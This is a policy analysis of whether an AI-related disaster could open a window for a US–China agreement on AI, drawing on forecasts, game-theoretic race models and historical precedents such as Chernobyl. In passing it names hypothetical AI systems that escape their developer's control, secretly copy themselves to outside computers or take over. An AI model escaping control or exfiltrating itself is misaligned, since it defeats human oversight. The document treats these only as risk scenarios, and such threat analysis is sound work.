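The chance that someone will design a pathogen with an AI model's help and start a pandemic with it is high enough to take seriously. AI systems have already increased the number of people who could do dangerous work on pathogens, the safeguards on the leading models are imperfect, and nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter. Such a pandemic would also be visceral, sudden and unexpected.

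Timing is less certain. A severe pandemic could occupy governments for a year or two while AI companies, whose work needs few people in the same room, carried on almost as before. By the time officials could turn to AI policy, the deadline might have passed.

The case starts to fail at attribution. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and about where the 1918 influenza began. Even if investigators proved that a pathogen came from a laboratory, it might carry no sign that an AI model had helped design it. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with the model, but the company that ran it may not have kept them or may prefer to hide them. The attacker could also have split the work between several accounts and models, and a careful attacker would avoid monitored services altogether.

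A backlash against AI might not come even if everyone accepted that AI was involved in a pandemic. Companies have long promoted AI as a tool for medicine, and scientists would almost certainly use it to develop a vaccine. The obvious response to a pandemic is to prepare better for pandemics, for example by using AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A government could do that well and spend a lot on it without restricting the development of more powerful AI.

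So an AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions of people and still not be a usable crisis. The MIRI researchers also doubt that military uses of AI or cyberattacks on infrastructure would create one, and they argue that nobody should wait for a warning shot before acting.

These conditions are set for an ambitious goal, an immediate halt to the development of more general AI. A smaller measure may not need all of them. The release of ChatGPT caused no visceral harm and produced at least as much enthusiasm as backlash, yet it helped to put rules for general-purpose models into European law. The chance that a crisis is usable therefore depends on what the organisation wants to use it for. A US–China pause on the largest training runs probably needs nearly all of the conditions, while an agreement to share information about accidents might need only attribution and good timing.

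### Shocks that people miss or misread

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that shocks can change what is politically possible, but argues that people who count on one have rarely thought about how it would unfold.

Near misses attract little attention. Leicht imagines an AI agent that orders pathogens until the seller becomes suspicious, or a laboratory model whose dangerous instructions are almost correct. Either would be alarming in a presentation, but few such cases would make national headlines. The probability of harm from AI may also rise while the harm itself stays at zero, in which case the public would see nothing until the first disaster. If the harm instead grew steadily, small disasters would give warning of big ones.

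Good safeguards could make this worse. They would stop the casual troublemakers who might otherwise cause small, survivable incidents, and leave only attackers with enough skill and money to get around them. The first visible harm might then be very large. A July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, gives some evidence of how much attention a less destructive event can get.

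Another problem is that AI's role in a crisis may be discovered late. In a serious cyberattack, people notice the blank screens and power cuts long before they ask how the attackers wrote their software. An attack made with AI's help might look like the work of an unusually capable group. Governments would then tighten the security rules for power companies while public attention was high, and learn about the AI model only after that attention had faded. Leicht makes the same point about pandemics, noting that serious discussion of a possible laboratory origin for COVID-19 began only years after the outbreak.

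The MIRI researchers are more optimistic about identifying AI's role in cyberattacks. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an operation in which its coding agent was doing most of the attackers' work. In a later breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the speed of the code changes revealed the use of AI. These cases suggest that investigators can sometimes identify AI's role quickly, at least when the attackers use a commercial service or don't try to hide it. But neither case was a catastrophe, and a state that attacked another's power grid would have stronger reasons to hide the evidence.

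Leicht recommends investing in the ability to trace harm to AI while there is still time to act on it. This complicates the earlier advice to treat a crisis as a matter of chance. The organisation can't affect whether an accident happens, but a small team of trusted investigators might affect whether people understand it in time. That work would raise p, whereas a draft treaty only raises the chance of a good agreement once a usable crisis has occurred.

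The first shock may also concern an issue other than extreme risk. A faked video of a senior official could cause a stock market panic and turn AI policy into a debate about faked videos. A wave of redundancies would bring unions and employers into the debate, and few of them would have reason to listen to specialists in extreme risk. Leicht suggests that these specialists build alliances with such groups beforehand, so that they still have some influence when another group's issue comes up.

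This matters more if the first shock has the largest effect. Leicht suspects that the biggest change comes when a politician first asks their staff what they think about AI. After that, parties take positions and officials write laws, so a second shock can change less. If that is right, a minor scandal that comes first could use up the best chance of getting a draft treaty adopted.

This is partly right, but it looks too strong as a general rule. ChatGPT's release was arguably that first evening for many governments, and their policies have kept changing since. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Few people would have predicted that from governments' positions in 2023.

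### A race that disasters do not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a more theoretical reason to expect little from a warning shot. In this model, which Tan first posted in December 2025, two countries race to deploy AGI. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth V and that the chance of its being safe is π. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The country that deploys pays a development cost of I, and the country that comes second gets a share S of the benefits. The expected results are:

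Deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country compares the two lines. Since the expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

Advantage of deploying first = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Suppose that V is 100, π is 50%, I is 10, the loser gets nothing, and each country would lose 200 in a disaster. Deploying first has an expected value of −60 and coming second has one of −100, so deploying first is better by 40. Now suppose that a warning shot convinces both countries that they would each lose 2,000 in a disaster. The expected values become −960 and −1,000. Deploying first is still better by 40, so the race continues.

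The result is worse if each country trusts its own engineers more than the other's. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. The advantage of deploying first is then 60 when D is 200, and 240 when D is 2,000. The more a country fears a disaster, the more it wants to make the decision itself rather than leave it to its rival. Tan calls this extra incentive a *saviour premium*. In this version of the model, a warning shot speeds up the race.

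The cancellation depends on an assumption about what happens when a country holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of causing the disaster. If there is some chance that the rival would hold back too, waiting could avoid the disaster altogether. Let q be the chance that the rival goes ahead anyway, and assume for simplicity that if neither country deploys, both get zero. With the loser's share also at zero, the advantage of deploying becomes:

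πV − I − (1 − q)(1 − π)D

When q is 100%, the last term disappears, which gives Tan's result. At any lower value, the harm from a disaster, D, affects the decision. In the example with D at 200, a country should deploy only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will deploy, and with D at 2,000, only if it is more than 96% sure. A warning shot that raised D tenfold would therefore stop a country that was 80% sure, but not one that was certain.

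Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should take the other's acceleration for granted. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which countries choose whether to race at all. In that model, cooperation can be stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Which model fits better depends on what Washington and Beijing believe about each other. A crisis might change those beliefs, as could talks and inspections. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let the leader slow down while the rival is still far behind, but expects monitoring to set off a sprint when one side is close to finishing.

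A warning shot would probably change π as well, because an accident is evidence of how likely a disaster is, as well as how bad it would be. Tan treats it only as evidence of how bad. In the original example, if an accident cut both countries' confidence in their own systems from 50% to below 10%, the expected prize would no longer cover the development cost, and neither country would gain by deploying first, whatever the value of D.

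The model also leaves out voters, companies and legislatures, which are the main actors in Kingdon's account of policy windows. Tan allows one exception, for a warning shot severe enough to make governments change the payoffs. Governments could, for example, make developers post a large bond that they lose if they deploy an uncertified system, or guarantee the loser a share of the benefits. If the two countries agreed to share equally, neither would gain by going first.

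That exception is very close to the definition of a usable crisis. The model is a good reason not to expect frightened rivals to slow down on their own, but a weaker reason not to prepare an agreement for them to sign. It also suggests that the organisation's draft should include inspections and some sharing of benefits, because a promise to pause alone would not change the incentive to race.

### Forecasts of the political response

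Few forecasters have been asked directly whether governments would respond well. One small example is Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), which asks whether the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. By December 2024, 22 forecasters had put the chance of that at 69%. The implied 31% chance of a sufficient response is about ten times Bensinger's 3% chance that a warning shot would make things a lot better. The two estimates measure different things, since a disaster with a million deaths is much larger than most warning shots and "insufficient" is open to interpretation, but the size of the gap shows how little agreement there is.

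The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel a more precise question, about when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The American action against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed, and it did not count because the company had already released them. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and new powers under the EU's AI Act. Those who expected a late one argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, and that voluntary restraint by companies would make official action less necessary.

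The question does not require a crisis, so the answers don't measure how many crises would be usable. They do suggest that experts consider some government restraint quite likely. But a government can restrict one company's product without anyone else's consent, so the 50% should not be used as the chance of a treaty between two rivals. Some LEAP forecasters were also hopeful about warning shots. They expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but gave no number for this.

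*Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study by the same institute, helps explain why people disagree about the response. Its loss-of-freedoms scenario more than doubled its few experts' estimates of the risk of extinction. But a question about an unlikely event can be less informative than such a large effect suggests. Suppose a warning shot has a 2% chance of happening and would raise an estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%. In the other 98% of cases, the estimate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

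*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also from 2024, describes how the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to find out why the two groups disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

People whose starting estimates differ this much would draw different conclusions from the same warning shot. Suppose a particular accident is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, a member of the concerned group who sees the accident should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 71%, while a sceptic should raise theirs from 0.12% to about 1.2%. The sceptic would still think catastrophe is remote, despite giving the accident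 the same weight as evidence.

A second accident of the same strength, independent of the first, would raise the sceptic's estimate to 11%, and a third would raise it to 55%. An escalating series might therefore persuade people whom a single shock would not, but it would use up some of the time left before the deadline. A sceptic might also support strong measures well before reaching 55%, since a 1% chance of losing everything justifies considerable effort to avoid it.

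### Two ways to get the number wrong

Multiplying the chances of meeting each condition on a list like MIRI's gives the chance of a usable crisis only if the conditions are independent, and they often aren't. An event that is visceral and sudden attracts more journalists and investigators, who are then more likely to find AI's role in it. If an organisation gives an event a 60% chance of meeting each of six conditions, multiplying gives a 4.7% chance of meeting all six, which is too low if meeting some conditions makes the others more likely.

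Suppose half of all events are loud, with a 90% chance of meeting each condition, and half are quiet, with a 30% chance. The average for each condition is still 60%, but the chance that an event meets all six is 27%, nearly six times the result of multiplying the averages. Almost all of that chance comes from the loud events. The simplest remedy is to estimate the chance of meeting each condition given that the event has already met the earlier ones.

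The correlation can also be negative. The most visceral disasters will probably come from the most capable AI systems, which arrive closest to the deadline. If so, a more visceral event is less likely to be timely, and multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent gives too high an estimate.

The opposite error is to study one kind of crisis, find that it is unlikely to be usable, and conclude that no crisis will be. Take five kinds of event:

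- an AI-assisted pandemic
- a cyberattack on a power grid
- armed robots turned on a crowd
- a collapse in the market for AI companies
- an AI system that escapes its developer's control

Suppose each of the five possible crises has a 40% chance of happening before the deadline and, if it happens, a 10% chance of being usable. Each then has a 4% chance of providing a usable crisis, half of what the organisation needs to break even. If the five are independent, the chance of no usable crisis is 0.96 to the fifth power, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one, more than double the break-even figure.

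That 18% would be too high if a single factor decided whether every kind of crisis was usable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that relations between Washington and Beijing are good enough for any crisis to lead to an agreement, and that otherwise none will. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the five events happens, so the chance of a usable crisis is 9%. Leicht's worry about the first shock would also lower the estimate. If only the first event counts, and it has a 10% chance of being usable, the chance of a usable crisis is again 9%. At 9%, the organisation would still narrowly prefer the draft to the lobbying.

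The 40% is made up, and it is high, since it implies that at least one of the five events is more likely than the mildest disaster in the Metaculus questions. The published forecasts are more useful for calculating what share of harmful events would have to be usable for p to reach 8%. That share is about half with LEAP's 16% by 2031, a fifth with Metaculus' 40% for the larger malfunction, and a tenth with its 80% for the smaller one. The tenth looks the easiest to reach, but an accident that costs $1 billion and kills nobody is also the least likely to get two governments to negotiate.

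These shares don't account for the chance that the draft is unfinished or out of date when the crisis comes, and including it would raise them. They also leave out windows that open without much direct harm, such as after a market crash, a frightening test result or the release of a product that changes how people see AI. None of the harm forecasts covers such windows, so an organisation that relies on them to get p above 8% has to estimate their probability itself.

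## Estimating how long the window stays open

A usable crisis opens a limited window for governments to adopt the organisation's draft. What they can do depends on how long the window lasts, how large a change they would accept during it, and how close the deadline is when it opens. A week of panic might be long enough for a president to order one company to withdraw a model, but too short to negotiate a treaty. A two-year window is no better than a six-month one if the deadline is six months away when the window opens.

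### How quickly attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs described the rise and fall of American interest in domestic problems in a 1972 essay, which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. At first only specialists worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who feel confident that somebody can solve the problem soon. The mood changes as people learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some get discouraged, others get bored or avoid the subject, and a newer issue takes its place. After that the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it had before the cycle began.

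Downs gave no typical length for the cycle and expected its stages to vary from issue to issue. Problems are most likely to go through it when they hurt a minority of people, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and no longer make exciting news. An AI accident that harmed a few thousand people while millions of others went on using the same products would fit this description well. The more hospitals and businesses rely on an AI system, the sooner people will notice what they would lose if it were switched off.

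Online records give a better idea of how long attention lasts. Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *Hurricanes and hashtags*, counted how often English-language posts on Twitter used each Atlantic hurricane's hashtag. A storm typically got 90% of its total attention within one to four days. Hurricane Harvey, the most damaging storm in the data, took 15 days. Hurricane Maria took 175 because the emergency in Puerto Rico went on for so long. Even so, Maria's peak daily attention was only about a ninth of Hurricane Irma's.

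*Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) found a similar pattern in visits to Wikipedia articles about air crashes. The first burst of interest lasted about three to ten days, regardless of the death toll. Among crashes with more than about 40 deaths, deadlier ones drew more readers on the busiest day.

If AI accidents follow the same pattern, a worse accident will draw more attention at its peak, but not necessarily for longer. How long attention lasts may depend more on whether the harm continues. A trading failure that froze markets for an afternoon might be out of the news in a week, while a rogue program that engineers could not remove from hospital networks might stay in the news for months. Clicks and hashtags are a poor measure of ministers' attention, though, and governments often act long after the public has lost interest.

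### From attention to legislation

Some of the best evidence on that delay comes from American gun laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws in all fifty states from 1990 to 2014. It compares the change in legislation after a mass shooting in the state where it happened with the change in other states over the same period. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends shared by all states, but it also removes any national response to a shooting, so it may understate the total effect.

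A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the following year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Luca and colleagues also found that an extra hour of television news coverage of guns in the ten days after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. Legislatures usually could not act until their next session, so the window for legislation stretched over much of the next year, even though public attention lasted only days. A president or a regulator can sometimes act while attention lasts, but passing a law usually takes longer.

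In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, a mass shooting increased the number of laws loosening gun restrictions by 115%. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on laws passed by Democratic legislatures. These estimates are less certain than the one for bills. The people who classified the laws often disagreed about them, so only 37% could be used to compare loosening with tightening, and the estimate for laws that tightened restrictions is imprecise.

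Shootings also seem to change few votes. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) uses roll-call votes to estimate the positions of 14,585 state legislators on guns from 2011 to 2022. Among the 90 legislators affected by 53 mass shootings in or near their districts, the average shift was close to zero, and the data rule out a shift larger than about a fifth of the standard deviation among legislators. One Republican in California told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had threatened to make speaking about gun control very expensive at the next election, though the researchers could not confirm this.

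These results would make sense if a shock puts an issue on the agenda but doesn't change what the people in power want, so they pass what they already favoured. In that case, a draft that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted before the crisis would probably fail, however long the window stayed open. Politicians have had less time to settle into positions on AI than on guns, so a shock might change more of their minds. Still, the organisation should find out which parts of its draft already have officials' support, because those parts are the most likely to be adopted.

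A small change can also make later changes easier. Downs noticed that agencies created at the height of public interest usually outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this part of his theory on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation or replacement of an agency. Activity peaked when public concern was greatest or just afterwards. In the five policy areas where a comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

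Peters and Hogwood grouped their data by decade, so they can't tell a six-month window from a two-year one. But their findings are a reason to put a small permanent body into the draft agreement, with the power to propose stricter rules later. The first window would then only have to stay open long enough to create that body.

### Lags after five shocks

Past crises show how long governments have taken to adopt binding measures. Each lag in this table is the time from the shock to the adoption of a major early measure.

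| Shock | Binding measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, March 28, 1979 | US emergency-planning rule, August 19, 1980 | Almost 17 months |
| Report of the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 16, 1987 | 28 months |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, April 26, 1986 | Convention on Early Notification, September 26, 1986 | 5 months |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, October 26, 2001 | 45 days |
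| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 15, 2008 | US bank rescue law, October 3, 2008 | 18 days |

How soon Congress acts after a crisis depends on the type of law. It authorised military force a week after the September 11 attacks, well before it expanded surveillance. After the 2008 financial collapse, Congress took 18 days to provide money for the banks but 22 months to pass the Dodd–Frank Act, which put new restrictions on them. Similarly, an AI crisis could lead to emergency spending on AI defences in the first month and limits on developers two years later, if at all.

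The Chernobyl case is the most encouraging for a US–China agreement because it involved rival powers during the Cold War. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* took effect only a month after its adoption. But it required little of the countries that joined. They had to report an accident's time, place and nature if radiation might cross a border, and they could go on building and running reactors as before. A duty to share information about AI accidents would be a roughly similar change.

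The Montreal Protocol restricted the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which makes it closer to a limit on training runs. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, two months after a framework convention, and the protocol followed more than two years later. It took effect on January 1, 1989, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline*. That was more than three and a half years after the report, but the damage to the ozone layer was slow enough that the protocol still came in time.

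Even a single regulator can take a long time to finish a rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first put *Emergency Planning* out for public comment in September 1979, less than six months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It then published a second proposal, held four regional workshops and worked through extensive comments before it finished the rule. The commission also considered more drastic action, such as shutting plants down immediately, but rejected it because of the harm to the country's energy supply. By the time of an AI crisis, governments may have a similar reason to reject a pause.

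In *After Disaster*, a comparison of several kinds of disaster, the political scientist Thomas Birkland argues that the visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. A model that secretly copied itself to outside computers might alarm engineers more than a collapsed power grid would, but its effects would be much harder to see.

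The table can't show how long windows usually last, because it includes only cases that ended in a binding measure. Windows that closed without one have no second date. A short lag also doesn't prove that a window was short, since Congress might still have passed the bank rescue as late as December 2008. Each lag is better evidence of how long that kind of measure takes than of how long politicians would have stayed interested.

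### The first 72 hours

According to some advice on preparing for AI warning shots, advocates have far less time than any of these lags would suggest. On this account, leading news organisations largely settle within 48 to 72 hours whether people see an event as one company's mistake or as a sign of a wider danger. The advice cites communication research by Robert Entman and Shanto Iyengar for this claim.

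Experiments that Iyengar published in 1991 support the idea that the way journalists present an event affects whom people blame for it. People watched television news reports on problems such as poverty and crime. Viewers of a report about one person's case tended to hold individuals responsible, while viewers of a report about general conditions were more likely to blame society or the government. Iyengar questioned people soon after they watched, so the experiments do not show whether a different report a month later would have changed their minds.

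Entman found that American journalists treated the Soviet Union's shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 as a moral outrage, but the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 mostly as a technical failure. His comparison shows how differently the press can present similar events, but neither it nor Iyengar's experiments establish a time after which the presentation can no longer change.

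The figures for hurricanes and air crashes give the claim some indirect support. If most people follow a story for only a few days, the explanation they hear then may be the only one they hear. But lawmakers keep arguing for much longer about what an event means. In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Within a month the state's Republican legislature had raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21. The following year it passed a law allowing more teachers to carry guns in schools.

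Official inquiries can also reopen the question. President Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island two weeks after the accident, and it reported that October, long after the initial news coverage had ended. An inquiry into an AI accident would give the organisation a second chance to be heard, on a date it could plan for.

The figure of 48 to 72 hours looks like a press-office rule of thumb rather than a research finding. Preparing a clear explanation and a list of journalists takes little work and is probably worth doing. But investigators may need weeks to find out what an AI system did, and an organisation that announces the wrong cause on the second day could lose the credibility it needs in the fifth month.

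### Whether the draft arrives in time

Governments can adopt an agreement only if the remaining work takes less time than the window lasts. Suppose that drafting and consultation would take 18 months from a standing start. If the organisation has prepared a draft and already discussed it with officials, the rest takes 5 months, because both governments still have to review the text, argue over it and get approval at home. As before, these numbers are inventions. Here is what happens with windows of three lengths:

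| Length of window | Without preparation (18 months) | With preparation (5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Too late | Too late |
| 9 months | Too late | In time |
| 24 months | In time | In time |

Only in the middle case does preparation determine whether an agreement is ready before the window closes. In the shortest window, even the prepared draft arrives two months late. In the longest, governments could write an agreement from scratch in time, though preparation would still bring it into effect 13 months sooner.

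If the organisation thinks there is a 50% chance of a 3-month window, a 30% chance of a 9-month window and a 20% chance of a 24-month window, preparation determines whether the text is finished on time in 30% of usable crises. Governments may still refuse to sign a finished text. If they would accept one in six, preparation adds five percentage points to the chance of an agreement. The original example used the same marginal effect, so the break-even probability is again 8%.

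Real windows do not come in three sizes. A smoother version assumes that a window is equally likely to close in any month, however long it has already been open. If the average length is M months, the chance that a window lasts at least x months is e^(−x/M). The chance that preparation makes the difference is then:

e^(−5/M) − e^(−18/M)

With an average of 9 months, this comes to 44%, which is close to the highest possible value. It falls to 34% if the average is 24 months and to 19% if it is 3 months. Preparation still has some value with a 3-month average because some windows last much longer than that.

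Cutting the remaining work further would help most if windows are short. If the organisation cut it from 5 months to 2, the figure for a 3-month average window would rise from 19% to 51%, while the figure for a 24-month average would rise only from 34% to 45%. A shorter agreement may be the simplest way to do this.

A treaty between two countries also needs both governments to be interested at the same time. Suppose Washington is interested for the first nine months after an accident, but Beijing becomes interested only after five months. The shared window then lasts four months, which is too short to finish a treaty even with a draft prepared in advance. An accident that harmed both countries at the same time would reduce this problem, and so would regular contact between officials who could tell each other when their governments' interest was changing.

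### How close the deadline is

The deadline can cut a window short. If a 24-month window opens 12 months before the deadline, governments can use only 12 months of it. The case then moves from the bottom row of the table towards the middle one, and preparation would decide the result. If the window opened only 4 months before the deadline, preparation would not help.

An agreement also has to be working before the deadline. If it takes 5 months to adopt the draft and another 12 to hire inspectors and give them access to data centres, the crisis must come at least 17 months before the deadline. In the earlier example with a deadline in five years, this requirement cuts the chance that the first crisis comes at a useful time from 45% to 33%.

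Nobody knows when the deadline is. If it is in 2031, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of when a seriously harmful AI event would happen imply that an event that happens by 2050 has about a three-in-four chance of coming too late to be usable. If it is in 2035, the chance is about half.

One AI safety researcher has guessed that there is about a 35% chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of a takeover in the first five years is 19%. The deadline for preventing a takeover would come before the takeover itself, perhaps by a year or more, because people would lose the ability to prevent it before they lost control. The same guess implies a 65% chance of no takeover within ten years, so the organisation should plan for a range of deadlines.

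In most areas of policy, a coalition that loses one fight can try again over several election cycles while the danger stays about the same. gabsherm argues that AI is different because systems could go from fairly limited to very dangerous within years. If so, there may be time for only a few windows before they do. This doesn't imply that politicians will lose interest in AI faster than in other issues, so an AI window could stay open as long as any other and still leave too little time.

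AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which makes the deadline harder to predict. Suppose the most dangerous systems are five years away at today's speed of research, and that the speed doubles after two years. The remaining three years of work would then take a year and a half, so the deadline would come after three and a half years. A crisis at the end of year three would leave six months to respond. An organisation that had not noticed the change would think it had two years, enough to write an agreement from scratch.

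More capable systems can cause more frightening accidents, so the events that alarm people may come late. Suppose the yearly rate of usable crises climbs steadily from zero to 0.4 in year five, instead of staying at 0.2. The chance of a crisis before the deadline is still 63%, but the chance that the first one comes in the last 17 months, too late for the agreement with inspectors, rises from 12% to 23%. The chance that the first crisis comes at a useful time also rises slightly, from 33% to 36%, because fewer crises come while the organisation is still writing.

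If a crisis comes late, governments will need a different kind of draft. With six months left, a treaty that takes 17 months to put into practice would come too late, but within weeks two governments might each order a temporary halt to the largest training runs. These orders would need far less text, and officials could partly check compliance by watching the power use of known data centres. A halt might also delay the deadline long enough for negotiators to finish the longer agreement. The length of the delay would depend on what companies could still do, since a lab that stopped training large models could keep improving its methods with smaller ones.

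## Estimating what preparation adds

The examples so far have assumed, for convenience, that the organisation's draft would add five percentage points (s1 − s0) to the chance of a good agreement after a usable crisis. People who recommend preparation mostly defend it by pointing to past crises in which governments acted well because experts, institutions and texts were ready. These cases explain how preparation can help, but they are a poor guide to how much it helps on average.

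### The Chatham House proposals

Wilkinson and colleagues make the most detailed case for preparing in a March 2026 report for Chatham House, a London think tank. They start by claiming that efforts to govern AI are deadlocked. The US can regulate its own AI companies whenever it likes, so it has no reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would let outsiders see its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Countries without leading AI companies mostly want access to the technology. International bodies have little power to enforce anything, and regulators are short of money and expertise. The UK gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major companies spend in a week. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including how large the risks are.

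Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can fix this. A crisis might, because it forces quick decisions and weakens the people who usually block them. They examine three crises.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once. Officials understood how a panic spreads between banks, and they had central banks and finance ministries that could act immediately. Governments then turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed new rules, called Basel III, on how much capital banks must hold. These reforms also affected poorer countries, which had little say in them.

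In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Internationally, WannaCry helped clarify that states should not attack hospitals, but it produced little else. No international body had the authority or a procedure to do more.

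COVID-19 did far more damage than either but produced few lasting international institutions or rules. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) could not make them cooperate. The pandemic treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025 leaves important commitments on sharing vaccines non-binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, and it occurs in a field with respected experts and working institutions. This table lists the preparations they recommend and the intended effects of each.

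| Preparation | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Draft treaties with a fixed core and interchangeable parts | Negotiators can adapt a text instead of starting one |
| "Red lines" agreed in advance | Emergency measures can begin without a debate about whether the event is serious enough |
| Networks of technical experts | Rival governments can reach a shared diagnosis |
| Private channels between governments | Leaders can exchange positions quickly and avoid escalation |
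| Emergency channels between companies and governments | Officials can find out what an AI system did |
| Crisis powers for governments and a formal crisis role for AI safety institutes | A recognised authority can demand data or restrict a system at once |
| Shutdown switches and automatic circuit breakers | Operators can contain the harm, which gives negotiators more time |
| Monitoring and cross-border response teams | Experts can detect and diagnose failures sooner |
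| Chips that report how they are used, and similar tools | Countries can check compliance with an agreement |
| Joint investigations and rehearsals | Governments can agree on a cause and explain it to the public |
| Support for poorer countries and shared protocols for companies | More parties have a reason to keep the reforms afterwards |

Only governments and companies can do most of this. The organisation could write the draft, run rehearsals and introduce experts to one another. The draft should settle the main obligations, leave room to adjust which sectors and actors it covers, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where it can.

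Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and don't estimate how much any of it would add. They also decline to define good governance, because its advocates range from people worried about extinction to people who want faster AI development. They therefore count a crisis as a success if it led to some kind of lasting change, whereas s1 and s0 are the chances of a *good* agreement.

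It is also hard to judge afterwards how well prepared the world was. Wilkinson and colleagues describe COVID-19 as a crisis with no institutional foundations. But WHO had existed since 1948, and since 2007 a revised treaty, the International Health Regulations, had required countries to report dangerous outbreaks quickly. An analyst in 2019 could reasonably have listed pandemics among the risks the world was better prepared for. If people rate an institution's strength only after they know how it performed, strong institutions will always appear to work.

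### Five conditions for an agreement

A separate comparison of past shocks, also written with AI in mind, identifies five conditions that seem to help a shock produce an international agreement:

- a trusted institution that can bring governments together and draft quickly
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a solution that is ready to use

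The organisation can influence the first and last of these. It might improve the evidence by supporting investigators, as Leicht recommends. It has almost no control over where the harm falls or whether the US and Chinese governments want to cooperate.

Chernobyl met all five. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion, and there was little doubt about where it had come from. The Soviet leadership had begun a policy of greater openness. Both Cold War blocs already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so nobody had to decide who should host the talks or which experts to trust.

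The IAEA also had much of the text. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, it had circulated model agreements on emergency assistance as early as 1967. Its *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) contained terms that two countries could "readily" agree to during an emergency. The terms covered who would direct foreign helpers, who would pay them and who would be liable for damage. Soviet experts had attended the 1982 meeting that recommended writing the guidelines. A second set, on reporting accidents and sharing information, followed in 1985.

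After Chernobyl, experts from 62 countries took only five weeks to draft two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The assistance convention covers most of the subjects in the 1984 guidelines, often under nearly the same headings, which is good evidence that negotiators used the earlier work. This is the strongest historical support for writing a draft in advance.

The same history shows that guidelines can do little before governments commit to them. Clayton (1987), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency*, points out that the 1985 guidelines were voluntary and too vague about which accidents countries should report. They made no difference in the first three days after the Chernobyl explosion, when other countries most urgently needed information and the Soviet government stayed silent.

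Clayton also suspects that the Soviet Union might have accepted binding rules without a major accident. It had supported a 1979 convention on protecting nuclear material and opened some of its civilian plants to inspection in 1985. If Clayton is right, s0 was high, and the drafts may have sped up the agreement without making it much more likely.

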